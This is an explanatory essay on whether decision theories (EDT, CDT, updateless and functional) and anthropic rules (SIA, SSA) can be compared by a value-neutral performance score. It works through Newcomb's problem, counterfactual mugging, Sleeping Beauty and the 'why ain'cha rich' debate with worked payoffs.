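# Whether decision theories and anthropic frameworks can be compared without presupposing values

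## What are decision theories and anthropic frameworks, and what would a neutral comparison be?

A decision theory is a rule for which option an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. An anthropic framework is a rule for what an agent should believe, given that it exists as some observer but doesn't know which one or, in some cases, what day it is. Philosophers have produced several rival theories of each kind. The rivals give the same answers in most everyday situations but different answers in a small set of thought experiments about predictors, copies and lost memories.

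Defenders of a theory often claim that it does better than the others, for example because its followers end up with more money or hold true beliefs more often. Any such claim relies on a performance score, a quantity used to rank the theories. There may be a score that people on all sides can accept, or every score may already depend on a view of what counts as a good result, for whom, and from which standpoint. Finding out which is true requires an understanding of the theories and of two thought experiments in which they give different answers.

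### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast this choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. Nothing the agent does now will change the contents of either box. The agent wants only to get as much money as possible.

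The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set the predictor's accuracy at 99%. The possible winnings are:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news, that is, the act with the highest expected value conditional on doing it. One-boxing is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. Conditional on one-boxing, then, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, and conditional on two-boxing it is 1% likely to be full:

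One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So a follower of EDT takes one box. With these prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Since the choice cannot affect what is in the opaque box, a follower of CDT uses the same probability of a full box, call it p, in evaluating both acts:

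One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The expected payoff of two-boxing is exactly $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing whatever p is, so the agent takes both boxes. If she thinks the box is almost certainly empty (p = 0.01), the expected payoff is $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. If she thinks it is almost certainly full (p = 0.99), the payoffs are $990,000 and $991,000.

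Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both multiply the value of each outcome by a probability and add up the results. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* traces their disagreement to the requirement that the states of the world (the columns of a decision table) be independent of the acts (the rows). He illustrates the requirement with a student who reasons that she will either pass an exam or fail it, and that in both cases she will have had more fun if she didn't study. Her reasoning fails because studying changes her chance of passing. The two theories define independence differently. EDT requires that the act be no evidence about the state, while CDT requires only that the act have no causal influence on it. The table for Newcomb's problem passes the causal test, and taking both boxes is better in every column. By the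 evidential test, the table repeats the student's error, and the columns need separate probabilities for each act.

Each camp accuses the other of something like the student's blunder. Two-boxers add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever she saw. One-boxers reply that they end up richer. Schwarz reports that the argument has gone on for more than fifty years with no consensus in sight.

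### Updateless and functional decision theory

EDT and CDT both evaluate an act in the light of everything the agent believes at the moment of choosing. Updateless decision theory does without that starting point. The agent follows the policy that looked best *ex ante*, before any of its present information came in. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed the idea on the discussion forum LessWrong, as a design for an agent that never explicitly updates its beliefs on what it observes. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a form in which the agent picks a whole policy at once. It considers every mapping f from possible inputs to outputs, and for each one computes

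EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E runs over the ways history might go, M(f, E) is how likely E is if the agent implements f, and U(E) is how good E would be. The agent finds the best mapping, and when an input arrives it simply looks up the corresponding output. Dai's first worked example, counterfactual mugging, shows the difference this makes. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Suppose the coin has landed heads. Paying now gains nothing, and followers of CDT and EDT refuse, although, as the wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, they would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them beforehand. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, against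 nothing for a policy of refusing. The updateless agent pays.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced, is closely related to CDT. A follower of CDT imagines changing her physical act and traces what that would cause. A follower of FDT imagines changing the output of her decision algorithm and traces what would follow everywhere that something runs or predicts that algorithm. Two working calculators both return 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though no signal passes between them. On this view, an accurate predictor and the agent are related in roughly the same way. In Newcomb's problem, FDT therefore yields the same figures as EDT, $990,000 and $11,000, and the same choice. The two theories diverge when a correlation has nothing to do with anyone's reasoning. Suppose a lesion causes people both to enjoy smoking and to develop cancer, while smoking itself is harmless.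 Refraining would be evidence that one doesn't have the lesion, so a follower of standard EDT refrains. (Some versions of EDT permit smoking here, but they also recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.) The lesion doesn't run or predict the agent's algorithm, so a follower of FDT smokes, as does a follower of CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT has a large gap, because nobody has yet shown how to work out from observation which facts depend on an algorithm's output in the way the theory requires.

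### Sleeping Beauty

All of these theories need probabilities. Anthropic frameworks supply some of them in cases where the agent does not know which observer she is or what time it is. Elga's (2000) *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* made one such case famous. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. Every awakening feels the same, and Beauty knows all of this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

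One answer is 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty, who knew all along that she would wake up, has learned nothing about how it landed. The other is 1/3, because if the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all awakenings would follow heads.

Elga defends 1/3. In his main argument, he lists three situations Beauty might be in: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so the two tails situations must be equally likely. Now suppose the researchers toss the coin after the Monday awakening, which would change nothing for Beauty. If she learned that it was Monday, she would know that the fair coin was still to be tossed, and should think heads and tails equally likely. Heads-and-Monday is therefore as likely as tails-and-Monday, which makes all three situations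 equally likely and gives heads a probability of 1/3, without counting awakenings in the long run. Opinion remains split, and Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, rejects both positions in favour of a hybrid.

The two leading anthropic frameworks are general rules that give these two answers. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, states both rules in terms of observer-moments. An observer-moment is an observer at a particular time, so Beauty on Monday and Beauty on Tuesday count separately. Each rule starts from a prior probability for each possible world, which here is 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails.

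The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) weights each possible world by the number of observers in it that one might be. In symbols, with n for the number of observer-moments in that world that have exactly one's present evidence:

SIA: weight of a world = prior × n

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) has one reason as if drawn at random from the observers of one's reference class in the actual world. The reference class is the set of observers, or moments of observers, from which one supposes oneself to be drawn. What counts is the share of that class with one's evidence. With r for the size of the class in a given world:

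SSA: weight of a world = prior × n / r

In both cases one then divides each weight by the sum of the weights, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For Beauty, let the reference class be the awakenings in the experiment:

| | Weight of heads | Weight of tails | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 × 2 = 1 | 1/3 |
| SSA | 1/2 × 1/1 = 1/2 | 1/2 × 2/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 |

SIA raises Beauty's credence in tails because she wakes more times if the coin lands tails, and any of those awakenings might be this one. SSA leaves her credence unchanged because every awakening in her reference class comes with the same evidence, whether the coin landed heads or tails.

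SIA and SSA sometimes agree. Carlsmith describes a case in which God tosses a coin and creates ten people either way. On heads, one of them gets a red jacket and nine get blue; on tails, all ten get red. Someone who finds herself in red should put heads at 1/11 under both SIA and SSA. They disagree when the number of observers depends on which hypothesis is true, and the gap can be extreme. If heads means one person in a white room and tails means a million people in rooms just like it, someone who wakes in such a room should put heads at about one in a million under SIA and at one in two under SSA.

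SSA's answers, unlike SIA's, also depend on the choice of reference class. Suppose heads produces one human and nine chimpanzees, tails produces ten humans, and you wake up human. If the reference class includes only humans, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2. If it also includes the chimpanzees, the probability drops to 1/11, which is what SIA gives with either class. The choice also affects Beauty's credence. If the class includes eight waking moments from her ordinary life, in which she knows that she is not in the experiment, then her evidence belongs to one moment in nine on heads and two in ten on tails. Her credence in heads is then 5/14, or about 0.36, and it falls towards 1/3 as more such moments are added. SSA therefore gives the familiar answer of 1/2 only for some reference classes. Nick Bostrom, who gave SSA its name, argues in the book chapter *Observation Selection Theory*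 that different observer-moments may permissibly use different classes, and that this leaves room for rational people to disagree.

### What a neutral comparison would require

Claiming that FDT performs better than CDT, or SIA better than SSA, requires a way to score them. A score is *neutral* here if adherents of every theory in the comparison could accept it without first giving up their theory, even if they dislike the result. For example, two weather forecasters with rival methods can agree to count the days on which each was right about rain, and the one who loses has no reason based on her method to object to the count.

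Whether a score is neutral in this sense depends on which theories are being compared. EDT and FDT agree on the expected utility of each act in Newcomb's problem, so their adherents could accept a score there that a causal decision theorist would reject. Every side would accept a score that gave all theories full marks, but it would be useless because it wouldn't rank them. The question is whether any score can be acceptable to all sides and still rank the theories.

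A score can depend on contested assumptions about which outcomes count. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and a twin who reasons exactly as she does. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. An agent who follows CDT and wants money only for herself defects, since that leaves her $1,000 better off whatever her twin does. If she cares just as much about her twin's money, she still follows CDT but cooperates, because that gives the pair more money whatever her twin does. If the twin cooperates, the pair gets $2,000,000 when she cooperates and $1,001,000 when she defects. If the twin defects, the pair gets $1,001,000 when she cooperates and $2,000 when she defects. Scoring her only by her own winnings would measure her against a goal she does not have.

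Cases with copies or repeated awakenings raise the question of how to add up results. Suppose Beauty has to name the result of the toss each time she wakes, and always answers "tails". Over a hundred runs with fifty heads and fifty tails, she is right at 100 of 150 awakenings, and in 50 of 100 runs. If she always answered "heads", she would be right at only 50 awakenings, but still in 50 runs. So "tails" is the better answer if we count awakenings, but the two answers tie if we count runs. The story doesn't settle whether a second correct answer in the same run has any extra value. The same choice of how to count arises when Beauty bets, and when an act benefits several copies of one person.

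The value assigned to an act also depends on the standpoint from which one evaluates it and the kind of "if" one uses. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 before the toss, but paying costs $100 after the coin has landed heads, even though the same agent wants the same thing, money for herself, at both times. In Newcomb's problem, the "if" can change while the standpoint stays the same. The agent should expect $990,000 if it turns out that she one-boxes, far more than if it turns out that she two-boxes. But if she one-boxed with the contents of the box held fixed, she would have $1,000 less than if she two-boxed.

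Which outcomes matter, and how to add them up across copies or awakenings, are questions of value in the ordinary sense, because they concern what an agent cares about. The choice of standpoint and of how to read "if" looks different, and the founders of the field treated it that way. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who distinguished causal from evidential theory in 1978, defined one quantity for how welcome an act is as news and another for how well it serves the agent's goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they based both on a single assessment of how desirable the final outcomes are. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, James Joyce, whose 1999 theorem covers both theories, described decision theories as "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated", not about value. Newcomb's problem fits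 that description, since the dispute persists even though the story stipulates the agent's only goal.

"Values" can have a narrow or a wide sense here. In the narrow sense, values are goals, which determine which outcomes matter, whose outcomes count, and how to add them up. In the wide sense, values also include the standard for judging a choice, including the standpoint from which it is judged and the meaning of "if" in "what would happen if I chose this".

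The border between an agent's decision theory and its goals is not always sharp. The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* recommends the same acts as updateless theories, but attributes them to cooperation with one's past self, which it places outside decision theory. On that account, an agent who pays Omega $100 is being loyal to an earlier self, which looks a good deal like a goal. On Dai's account, she makes the same payment because it is part of the best policy.

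The strength of the claim that no comparison is free of values depends on whether it is read narrowly or widely. The narrow claim is that every score's ranking rests on some assumption about goals. A case in which both sides agree completely about the goal but still reject each other's scores would count against the narrow claim and support the wide one.

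## Does earning more money show that a decision theory is better?

The oldest way to compare decision theories is by how much money their followers earn. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, so one-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis (1981) used this taunt as the title of his paper, *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, and defended two-boxing against it.

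### The argument and the causalist reply

Wells (2019) sets out two versions of the argument in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. In the simpler one, the first premise is that an option is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return, and the second is that one-boxing has the highest expected return. It follows that one-boxing is the only rational choice. With a predictor who is 90% reliable, the expected return is $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. But expected return in this sense is what people should maximise according to EDT, so the first premise restates EDT, and a causalist (an adherent of CDT) has no reason to grant it.

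Wells thinks the argument does better as an inference to the best explanation:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT are richer on average than people who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice in this problem and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. Therefore EDT gives rational advice in this problem and CDT gives irrational advice.

Causalists accept the first premise, which follows from the story, but reject the second. Their standard reply, which Gibbard and Harper gave in 1978 and Lewis and Joyce later endorsed, is that one-boxers and two-boxers don't have the same opportunities. The typical one-boxer is rich because the predictor put a million dollars in front of her before she chose. She could have had $1,001,000 and settled for $1,000,000. The typical two-boxer could choose only between $1,000 and nothing, and took the $1,000.

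Wells illustrates the reply with an observer who fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both, the one-boxers will be far richer, but they owe that to their eye colour, and each has given up $1,000. (EDT recommends taking both boxes here, because someone who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about it from her choice.) Causalists say that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem works from a brain scan, one-boxers likewise owe their money to a feature of their brains.

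Causalists sometimes express this by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, objects that the predictor rewards anyone it expects to one-box, whatever their reasoning. He is right, but causalists can drop the slogan and claim only that the agent can't control what is in the box by the time she chooses, so a fair comparison must hold the contents fixed. Among people whose opaque boxes hold the same amount, two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers.

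One-boxers see no reason to divide people up like that. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, also attacks the claim about opportunities. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* discusses examples from the free will literature in which a person acts on her own, but a hidden intervener would have forced the same act if she had shown any sign of choosing otherwise. Many philosophers say that she had no opportunity to do anything else. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees cannot also excuse the two-boxer by saying that she never had an opportunity to get more than $1,000. Causalists can avoid this conclusion by saying that the person in the free will example did have the opportunity to act differently.

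### Cases in which followers of EDT end up poorer

Lewis looked for a problem in which two-boxers could return the taunt, and concluded that there was none. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, offered one. Mary bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game she must choose one of two bets:

| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) |
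|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Always backing the Yankees earns an average of $0.70 per game (0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70), while always backing the Red Sox loses an average of $0.70 per game (0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70).

Just before Mary chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. If she hears that she will win, then as a follower of EDT she expects $1 from a bet on the Yankees and $2 from a bet on the Red Sox. If she hears that she will lose, she expects to lose $2 on the Yankees and $1 on the Red Sox. The Red Sox look better in both cases, so she backs them every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causalist works from the probability that the Yankees will win the game, which she still puts at 90%, and makes 70 cents a game. (Arntzenius has to assume that the causalist has no opinion about which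 bet she is going to make. If she were sure that she would back the Yankees, and then heard that she would lose, she would conclude that the Red Sox were about to win.)

Ahmed and Price (2012) raise two objections in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, one of which is that the example is subtly incoherent. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) reject EDT, but in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* they also find it odd that anyone should have forecasts of whether a bet will win, and that the argument applies only to long-run tendencies. Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* gives a further answer, which Schwarz (2021) discusses in the blog post *Why ain'cha rich?* On Ahmed's view, a choice counts against a theory only if the agent could foresee from her evidence at the time that it would do worse. Once Mary knows that she will win, she can foresee that betting on the Red Sox would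 pay $2 and betting on the Yankees only $1.

This defence of Mary closely resembles the causalist's defence of two-boxing. Among gamblers told they will win, those who back the Red Sox make more than those who back the Yankees, and among gamblers told they will lose, Red Sox backers lose less. Red Sox backers are poorer overall because they are told they will lose before 90% of games, while Yankees backers are told this before only 10%. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers do better than one-boxers whether the opaque box is full or empty, but they do worse overall because theirs is usually empty. Causalists group people by what lies outside their control, while Ahmed groups them by what they know. Schwarz, a two-boxer, objects that judging a choice by its expected payoff conditional on the act, given the agent's evidence, is just checking whether the choice conforms to EDT.

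Wells describes a case meant to give both agents the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which gets her nothing extra. A predictor has already forecast which she will do and set a light. If the box contains the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on. If it contains the bill and he expects her to pay for it, he turns the light off. Otherwise he tosses another fair coin to decide. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

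If the predictor is perfect, a follower of EDT who has seen the light expects the following amounts:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | +$3,000 | +$2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

When the light is on, for example, paying would prove that the predictor expected her to pay, in which case the light can be on only if the box contains the cheque. So she would pay for the box whatever the light showed. She knows this beforehand, so she expects looking to cost her $2,000 on average, since she would gain $3,000 half the time and lose $7,000 the other half. If she instead pays the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing the light, she will take the box for free, gaining $4,000 half the time and losing $6,000 the other half. That is an average loss of only $1,000, so she pays the fee. A causalist looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free, and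 gains $1,000 on average.

A fair coin determines whether the box is full for both of them, so they have the same chance of a full box, and Wells concludes that EDT is false. Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, replies that Wells's claim is not true of any single decision problem. He identifies four problems that the case could describe, and followers of EDT do at least as well as causalists in each. Isaacs and Levinstein object that the two agents have different beliefs about themselves. At the start, one expects to pay for the box if she looks at the light, and the other expects to take it for free. If a decision problem includes the agent's beliefs, as it does in both theories, the two agents face different problems.

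Wells considers a related excuse, that the follower of EDT loses money only because she can't commit in advance to taking the box for free. He replies that the causalist can't commit either, and still makes money. That seems to answer the excuse, but the two agents' beliefs still differ. Someone who thinks that agents need only have the same external circumstances can accept the comparison, and causalists take that view of Newcomb's problem too.

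### Paying for better news

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case that needs no exotic predictor. A gang has kidnapped John and tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. First they show him a light in each of two rounds. If the coin landed tails, the light has a 90% chance of being red and is otherwise green. If it landed heads, these chances are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that it will be red in any later round too. After each round, the gang erases his memory of it. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he now sees a red light.

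Paying cannot affect the coin, so followers of CDT and FDT both keep their dollar. A follower of EDT pays. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he does, he must have paid in any earlier round in which he saw red, so he may have rigged the light he now sees, which makes it weaker evidence of tails. How confident he should then be depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this problem by adding a second coin that makes the light bright in one round and dim in the other, so that no two of his experiences are alike. They argue that all the major views about such reasoning then imply that John should be about 86.7% confident in tails if he pays. That reduction from 90% is worth a dollar to someone who cares far more about torture than about a dollar.

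Paying looks worthwhile only because it is evidence of a lower chance of torture. The gang tortures about 500 of every 1,000 prisoners who always pay, and about the same number of every 1,000 who never pay. The payers see about 1,090 red lights, 945 of them after the coin has landed tails, while the others see about 1,000, 900 of them after tails. Paying lowers the share of red lights that mean torture from 90% to 86.7% by adding red lights. Isaacs and Levinstein compare it to paying a company that forecasts your migraines to send you false alarms as well, so that each warning is less alarming.

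If we count prisoners, the riches argument goes against EDT. A follower of CDT can accept that count, because payers and non-payers have the same chance of tails whatever they do. So can a follower of FDT, who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. A follower of EDT can still appeal to Ahmed's standard, since on the evidence John has when he sees red, torture is less likely conditional on paying. But that amounts to counting red lights, and John doesn't care how many there are. Followers of EDT therefore have a harder time explaining this case away than Arntzenius's or Wells's. The case doesn't help rank CDT against FDT, because the two agree about it.

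### Counting the wealth that a choice creates

A causalist who rejects the riches argument still has to explain how choosing well is connected to doing well. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow looks for an explanation through a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe first suggests comparing the two of them over the same long run of games, with the opaque box full equally often for both. But suppose the box is full 10% of the time, as it would be for a two-boxer facing a predictor who is 90% reliable. The predictor would then be wrong about a one-boxer nine times out of ten. We can equalise the contents of the boxes or the accuracy of the predictor, but not both. Erica uses a similar game to argue that the comparison is unfair because it sets someone predictable against someone who isn't.

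So Chloe stops trying to equalise opportunities and counts something else. She lets each of them keep her own long run, and asks how much more or less money each got than the other option would have brought her on the same occasions:

Wealth created by A = Σ Pr(K | A) × [V(A, K) − V(B, K)]

Here K runs over the ways things might be that are outside the agent's control, V(A, K) is the money that option A yields if K is the case, and B is the other option. For a predictor who is 90% reliable, this gives

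One box: $900,000 − $901,000 = −$1,000

Both boxes: $101,000 − $100,000 = $1,000

Erica is richer than Chloe, but Erica's choices have made her $1,000 poorer than she would otherwise have been, while Chloe's have made her $1,000 richer. Chloe compares Erica to an heir. We judge whether an heir invests wisely by what they did with their inheritance, not by how large it was.

In another of Gallow's games, one envelope contains $20. The other contains $100 if a predictor, who is right 90% of the time, forecast that the player would take the $20, and is empty otherwise. Players who take the $20 give up an average of $70, because the other envelope would have brought them $90 on average. Players who take the other envelope give up an average of only $10, because they make $10 on average and could have had $20. The uncertain envelope therefore does better on Chloe's score, even though players who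 choose it make half as much money on average.

Erica isn't convinced. She says she gave up a thousand dollars to get a million. Chloe replies that the million was there whether or not Erica gave up the thousand. Erica agrees that she didn't cause it to be there, but thinks she can take credit for it because her choice was good enough evidence that it was there. The score was supposed to settle this dispute, but its formula gives people credit only for differences that their acts cause, so a causalist can accept it and a follower of EDT can't. Gallow's dialogue ends with neither having persuaded the other.

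### Testing theories instead of acts

The most forceful defenders of riches as a test apply it to whole ways of deciding. Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that "Rational agents should WIN." He recommends looking first at which agents leave with the most money, and only then working out what is reasonable. He allows that some contests are unfair, such as one that rewards people for having a gene or for reasoning in a particular way. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards people only for the choice it foresees them making, and anyone can make that choice. Yudkowsky adds that a rational person should never envy someone else's mere choice, since she could make the same one.

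Yudkowsky quotes Joyce's reply on behalf of Rachel, an imaginary two-boxer. Rachel admits that she would be better off if she were the type of person who takes one box. She says she envies the options that such people get, but she still thinks it right to take the extra $1,000 given her own options. Yudkowsky answers that her type, as far as the predictor is concerned, is nothing but her disposition to choose.

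Greene proposes to meet the demand by testing decision theories as a pharmacologist tests a treatment, varying it, holding everything else fixed, and recording the results. The experiments are thought experiments, and we have to decide what to vary. If we vary the act and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If we vary the agent's theory, the prediction varies too, because a reliable predictor responds to what kind of decision-maker the agent is. Agents whose theory recommends one-boxing then tend to get a million dollars, and the others tend to get a thousand. Greene calls a theory that does well on this second test "success-first". The test uses only causal notions, so it doesn't rely on an evidential conception of expected value. Greene also thinks it odd to treat rationality as a handicap. He suggests that once we remove differences in ability, accuracy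 of belief and luck, the people who do best are the most rational.

This test doesn't favour EDT. Suppose that both boxes are transparent. Followers of CDT and EDT would both take everything they saw, so a reliable predictor leaves the large prize out. People who would leave the $1,000 behind even when they could see the million usually find the million there. Arntzenius calls such people insane and argues that their wealth proves that being rich is no sign of rationality. Greene counts their wealth in favour of their theory. In the smoking lesion case, neither a person's choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion, so Greene's test favours smoking.

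A causalist can accept that Greene's results show which theory it would be most profitable to have, as Rachel already has, and still deny that they show which act is rational for someone standing in front of the boxes. Greene accepts that this position is consistent. He writes that anyone who thinks the causal effects of acts determine rationality should just grant that rational agents end up worse off in Newcomb's problem.

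The result also depends on when the experiment starts. Greene starts it when the agent could adopt a theory. If the predictor made the forecast before she was born, her theory cannot have influenced it, and Greene says we would then be testing whatever produced the agent rather than her theory. Yet the sum in the box and its connection to her choice could be the same either way. So even this test requires us to choose a moment from which to judge the agent, and a causalist would choose the moment of action.

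Schwarz traces the whole dispute to different views of what it takes for two people to face the same choice. He holds fixed everything relevant that is outside the agent's control, which makes two-boxers the winners. Ahmed holds fixed the agent's information, which makes one-boxers the winners when the box is opaque but not when it is transparent. Defenders of FDT would treat the opaque and transparent versions of Newcomb's problem as relevantly alike. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his standard without assuming his own theory, and he thinks the others can't justify theirs without doing the same. Bales, in *Richness and rationality*, agrees that the argument from riches doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate. Rachel and the one-boxer she envies have the same goal, and they agree on how much each of them took home.

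## Is there a score that every decision theory would accept?

Counting money didn't settle the dispute because the two sides disagreed about whose winnings to compare. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in decision theory, claims more generally in the post *The Lack of Performance Metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* that there is no agreed way to tell which of two theories does better, even on a single problem. He suggests that finding one may be "decision theory-complete", meaning that settling on a score is probably as hard as settling on a decision theory, and that it is fairly easy to match plausible scores with plausible theories.

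Each decision theory is a rule for maximising some quantity, and no rival can beat it if we use that quantity as the score. Conversely, any score that gives every option a number also defines a decision theory, "choose the option with the highest number", which comes first on that score.

### Three scores applied to two problems

EDT, CDT and updateless decision theory each have a score of this kind. The three scores differ only in the probabilities they use:

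Conditional score: Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Intervention score: Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

Policy score: Σ P₀(o | f) × U(o)

The variable o ranges over possible outcomes, U(o) is the value of outcome o, and a is an act. The notation do(a) means that an outside intervention sets the act to a without changing anything the act doesn't cause. In the policy score, f is a policy and P₀ gives the probabilities before the agent observes anything.

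The table applies the scores to Newcomb's problem, with a 99% reliable predictor, and to counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed heads and Omega has asked for the $100. Here p is the probability that the opaque box is full.

| | Conditional score | Intervention score | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: take one box | $990,000 | p × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Newcomb: take both boxes | $11,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $11,000 |
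| Mugging: pay | −$100 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Mugging: refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Only the policy score favours paying, because it alone ignores how the coin landed.

A follower of EDT takes one box and refuses to pay. A follower of CDT takes both boxes and refuses. An updateless agent takes one box and pays. If each of them faces both problems once, their totals are:

| | Conditional score | Intervention score | Policy score |
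|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | p × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| CDT | $11,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Updateless | $989,900 | p × $1,000,000 − $100 | $994,950 |

Each theory comes first on its own score and on no other.

CDT comes first on the intervention score only if we use the same p for all three agents. If we used the chance that each agent's own box is full, p would be 0.99 for the two one-boxers and 0.01 for the two-boxer, and CDT would come last. Causalists insist on a single p because they want to hold the contents of the boxes fixed. The policy score also depends on the assumption that the predictor's forecast responds to the agent's policy. If the forecast came from a gene that also shapes people's policies, we would again have to decide whether "if she had this policy" means learning that she has it or giving it to her.

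Appealing to dominance doesn't avoid these choices. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that every expected utility theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't decide between theories. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever p is, but this comparison holds the forecast fixed while the act changes. If we instead hold fixed the link between the forecast and the output of the agent's algorithm, switching from one box to two makes her worse off. And if one act "dominates" another whenever it has the higher conditional score, then refraining dominates smoking in the smoking lesion case. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare how much utility each theory tends to achieve in practice, which brings back the question of which agents to compare.

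The conditional score can be estimated from observation alone, but a causalist can grant this and still deny that the score is more objective than the others. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) notes that one can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what each one observed, chose and received. CDT also needs data from interventions, or assumptions that stand in for them. In the smoking lesion case, a survey would show more cancer among smokers, while an experiment that randomly assigned people to smoke or not would show that smoking is harmless. The survey is easier to carry out, but that doesn't make it the better guide to whether to smoke.

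### Eight readings of "better"

The three scores don't exhaust the possibilities. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a blog post also published on LessWrong, starts from the fact that a physical agent will do whatever its makeup leads it to do. To compare theories we therefore have to imagine some change, and there are many changes we could imagine. The post lists eight things that someone might mean by saying that theory X is better than theory Y:

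1. If a miracle overrode the agent's makeup at the moment of choice, acting as X prescribes would turn out better than acting as Y prescribes.
2. Actual agents who more often choose what X favours do better.
3. Actual agents who adopt or apply X do better.
4. If a miracle occurred earlier, when the agent's makeup took shape, the agent would do better if its behaviour then fitted X than if it fitted Y.
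5. The agent would do better if that earlier miracle made it apply X than if it made it apply Y.
6. Agents whose makeup inclines them to adopt X when they consider the matter do better.
7. Programmers whose agents reason in a way that favours X's choice produce agents that do better.
8. Programmers who themselves accept or apply X produce agents that do better.

A miracle at the moment of choice favours CDT because it breaks the connection between the agent's action and the prediction, so taking both boxes always yields an extra $1,000.

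The record of what actual agents choose is sure to favour EDT only if we compare people who have the same evidence, as Ahmed does. The post's claim that the record favours EDT more or less by definition is slightly too strong, because EDT takes account of everything the agent knows, while the record includes people who know different things. Among Arntzenius's baseball gamblers, for example, those who back the Yankees make more money over the season, but a follower of EDT who has heard the predictor's forecast backs the Red Sox.

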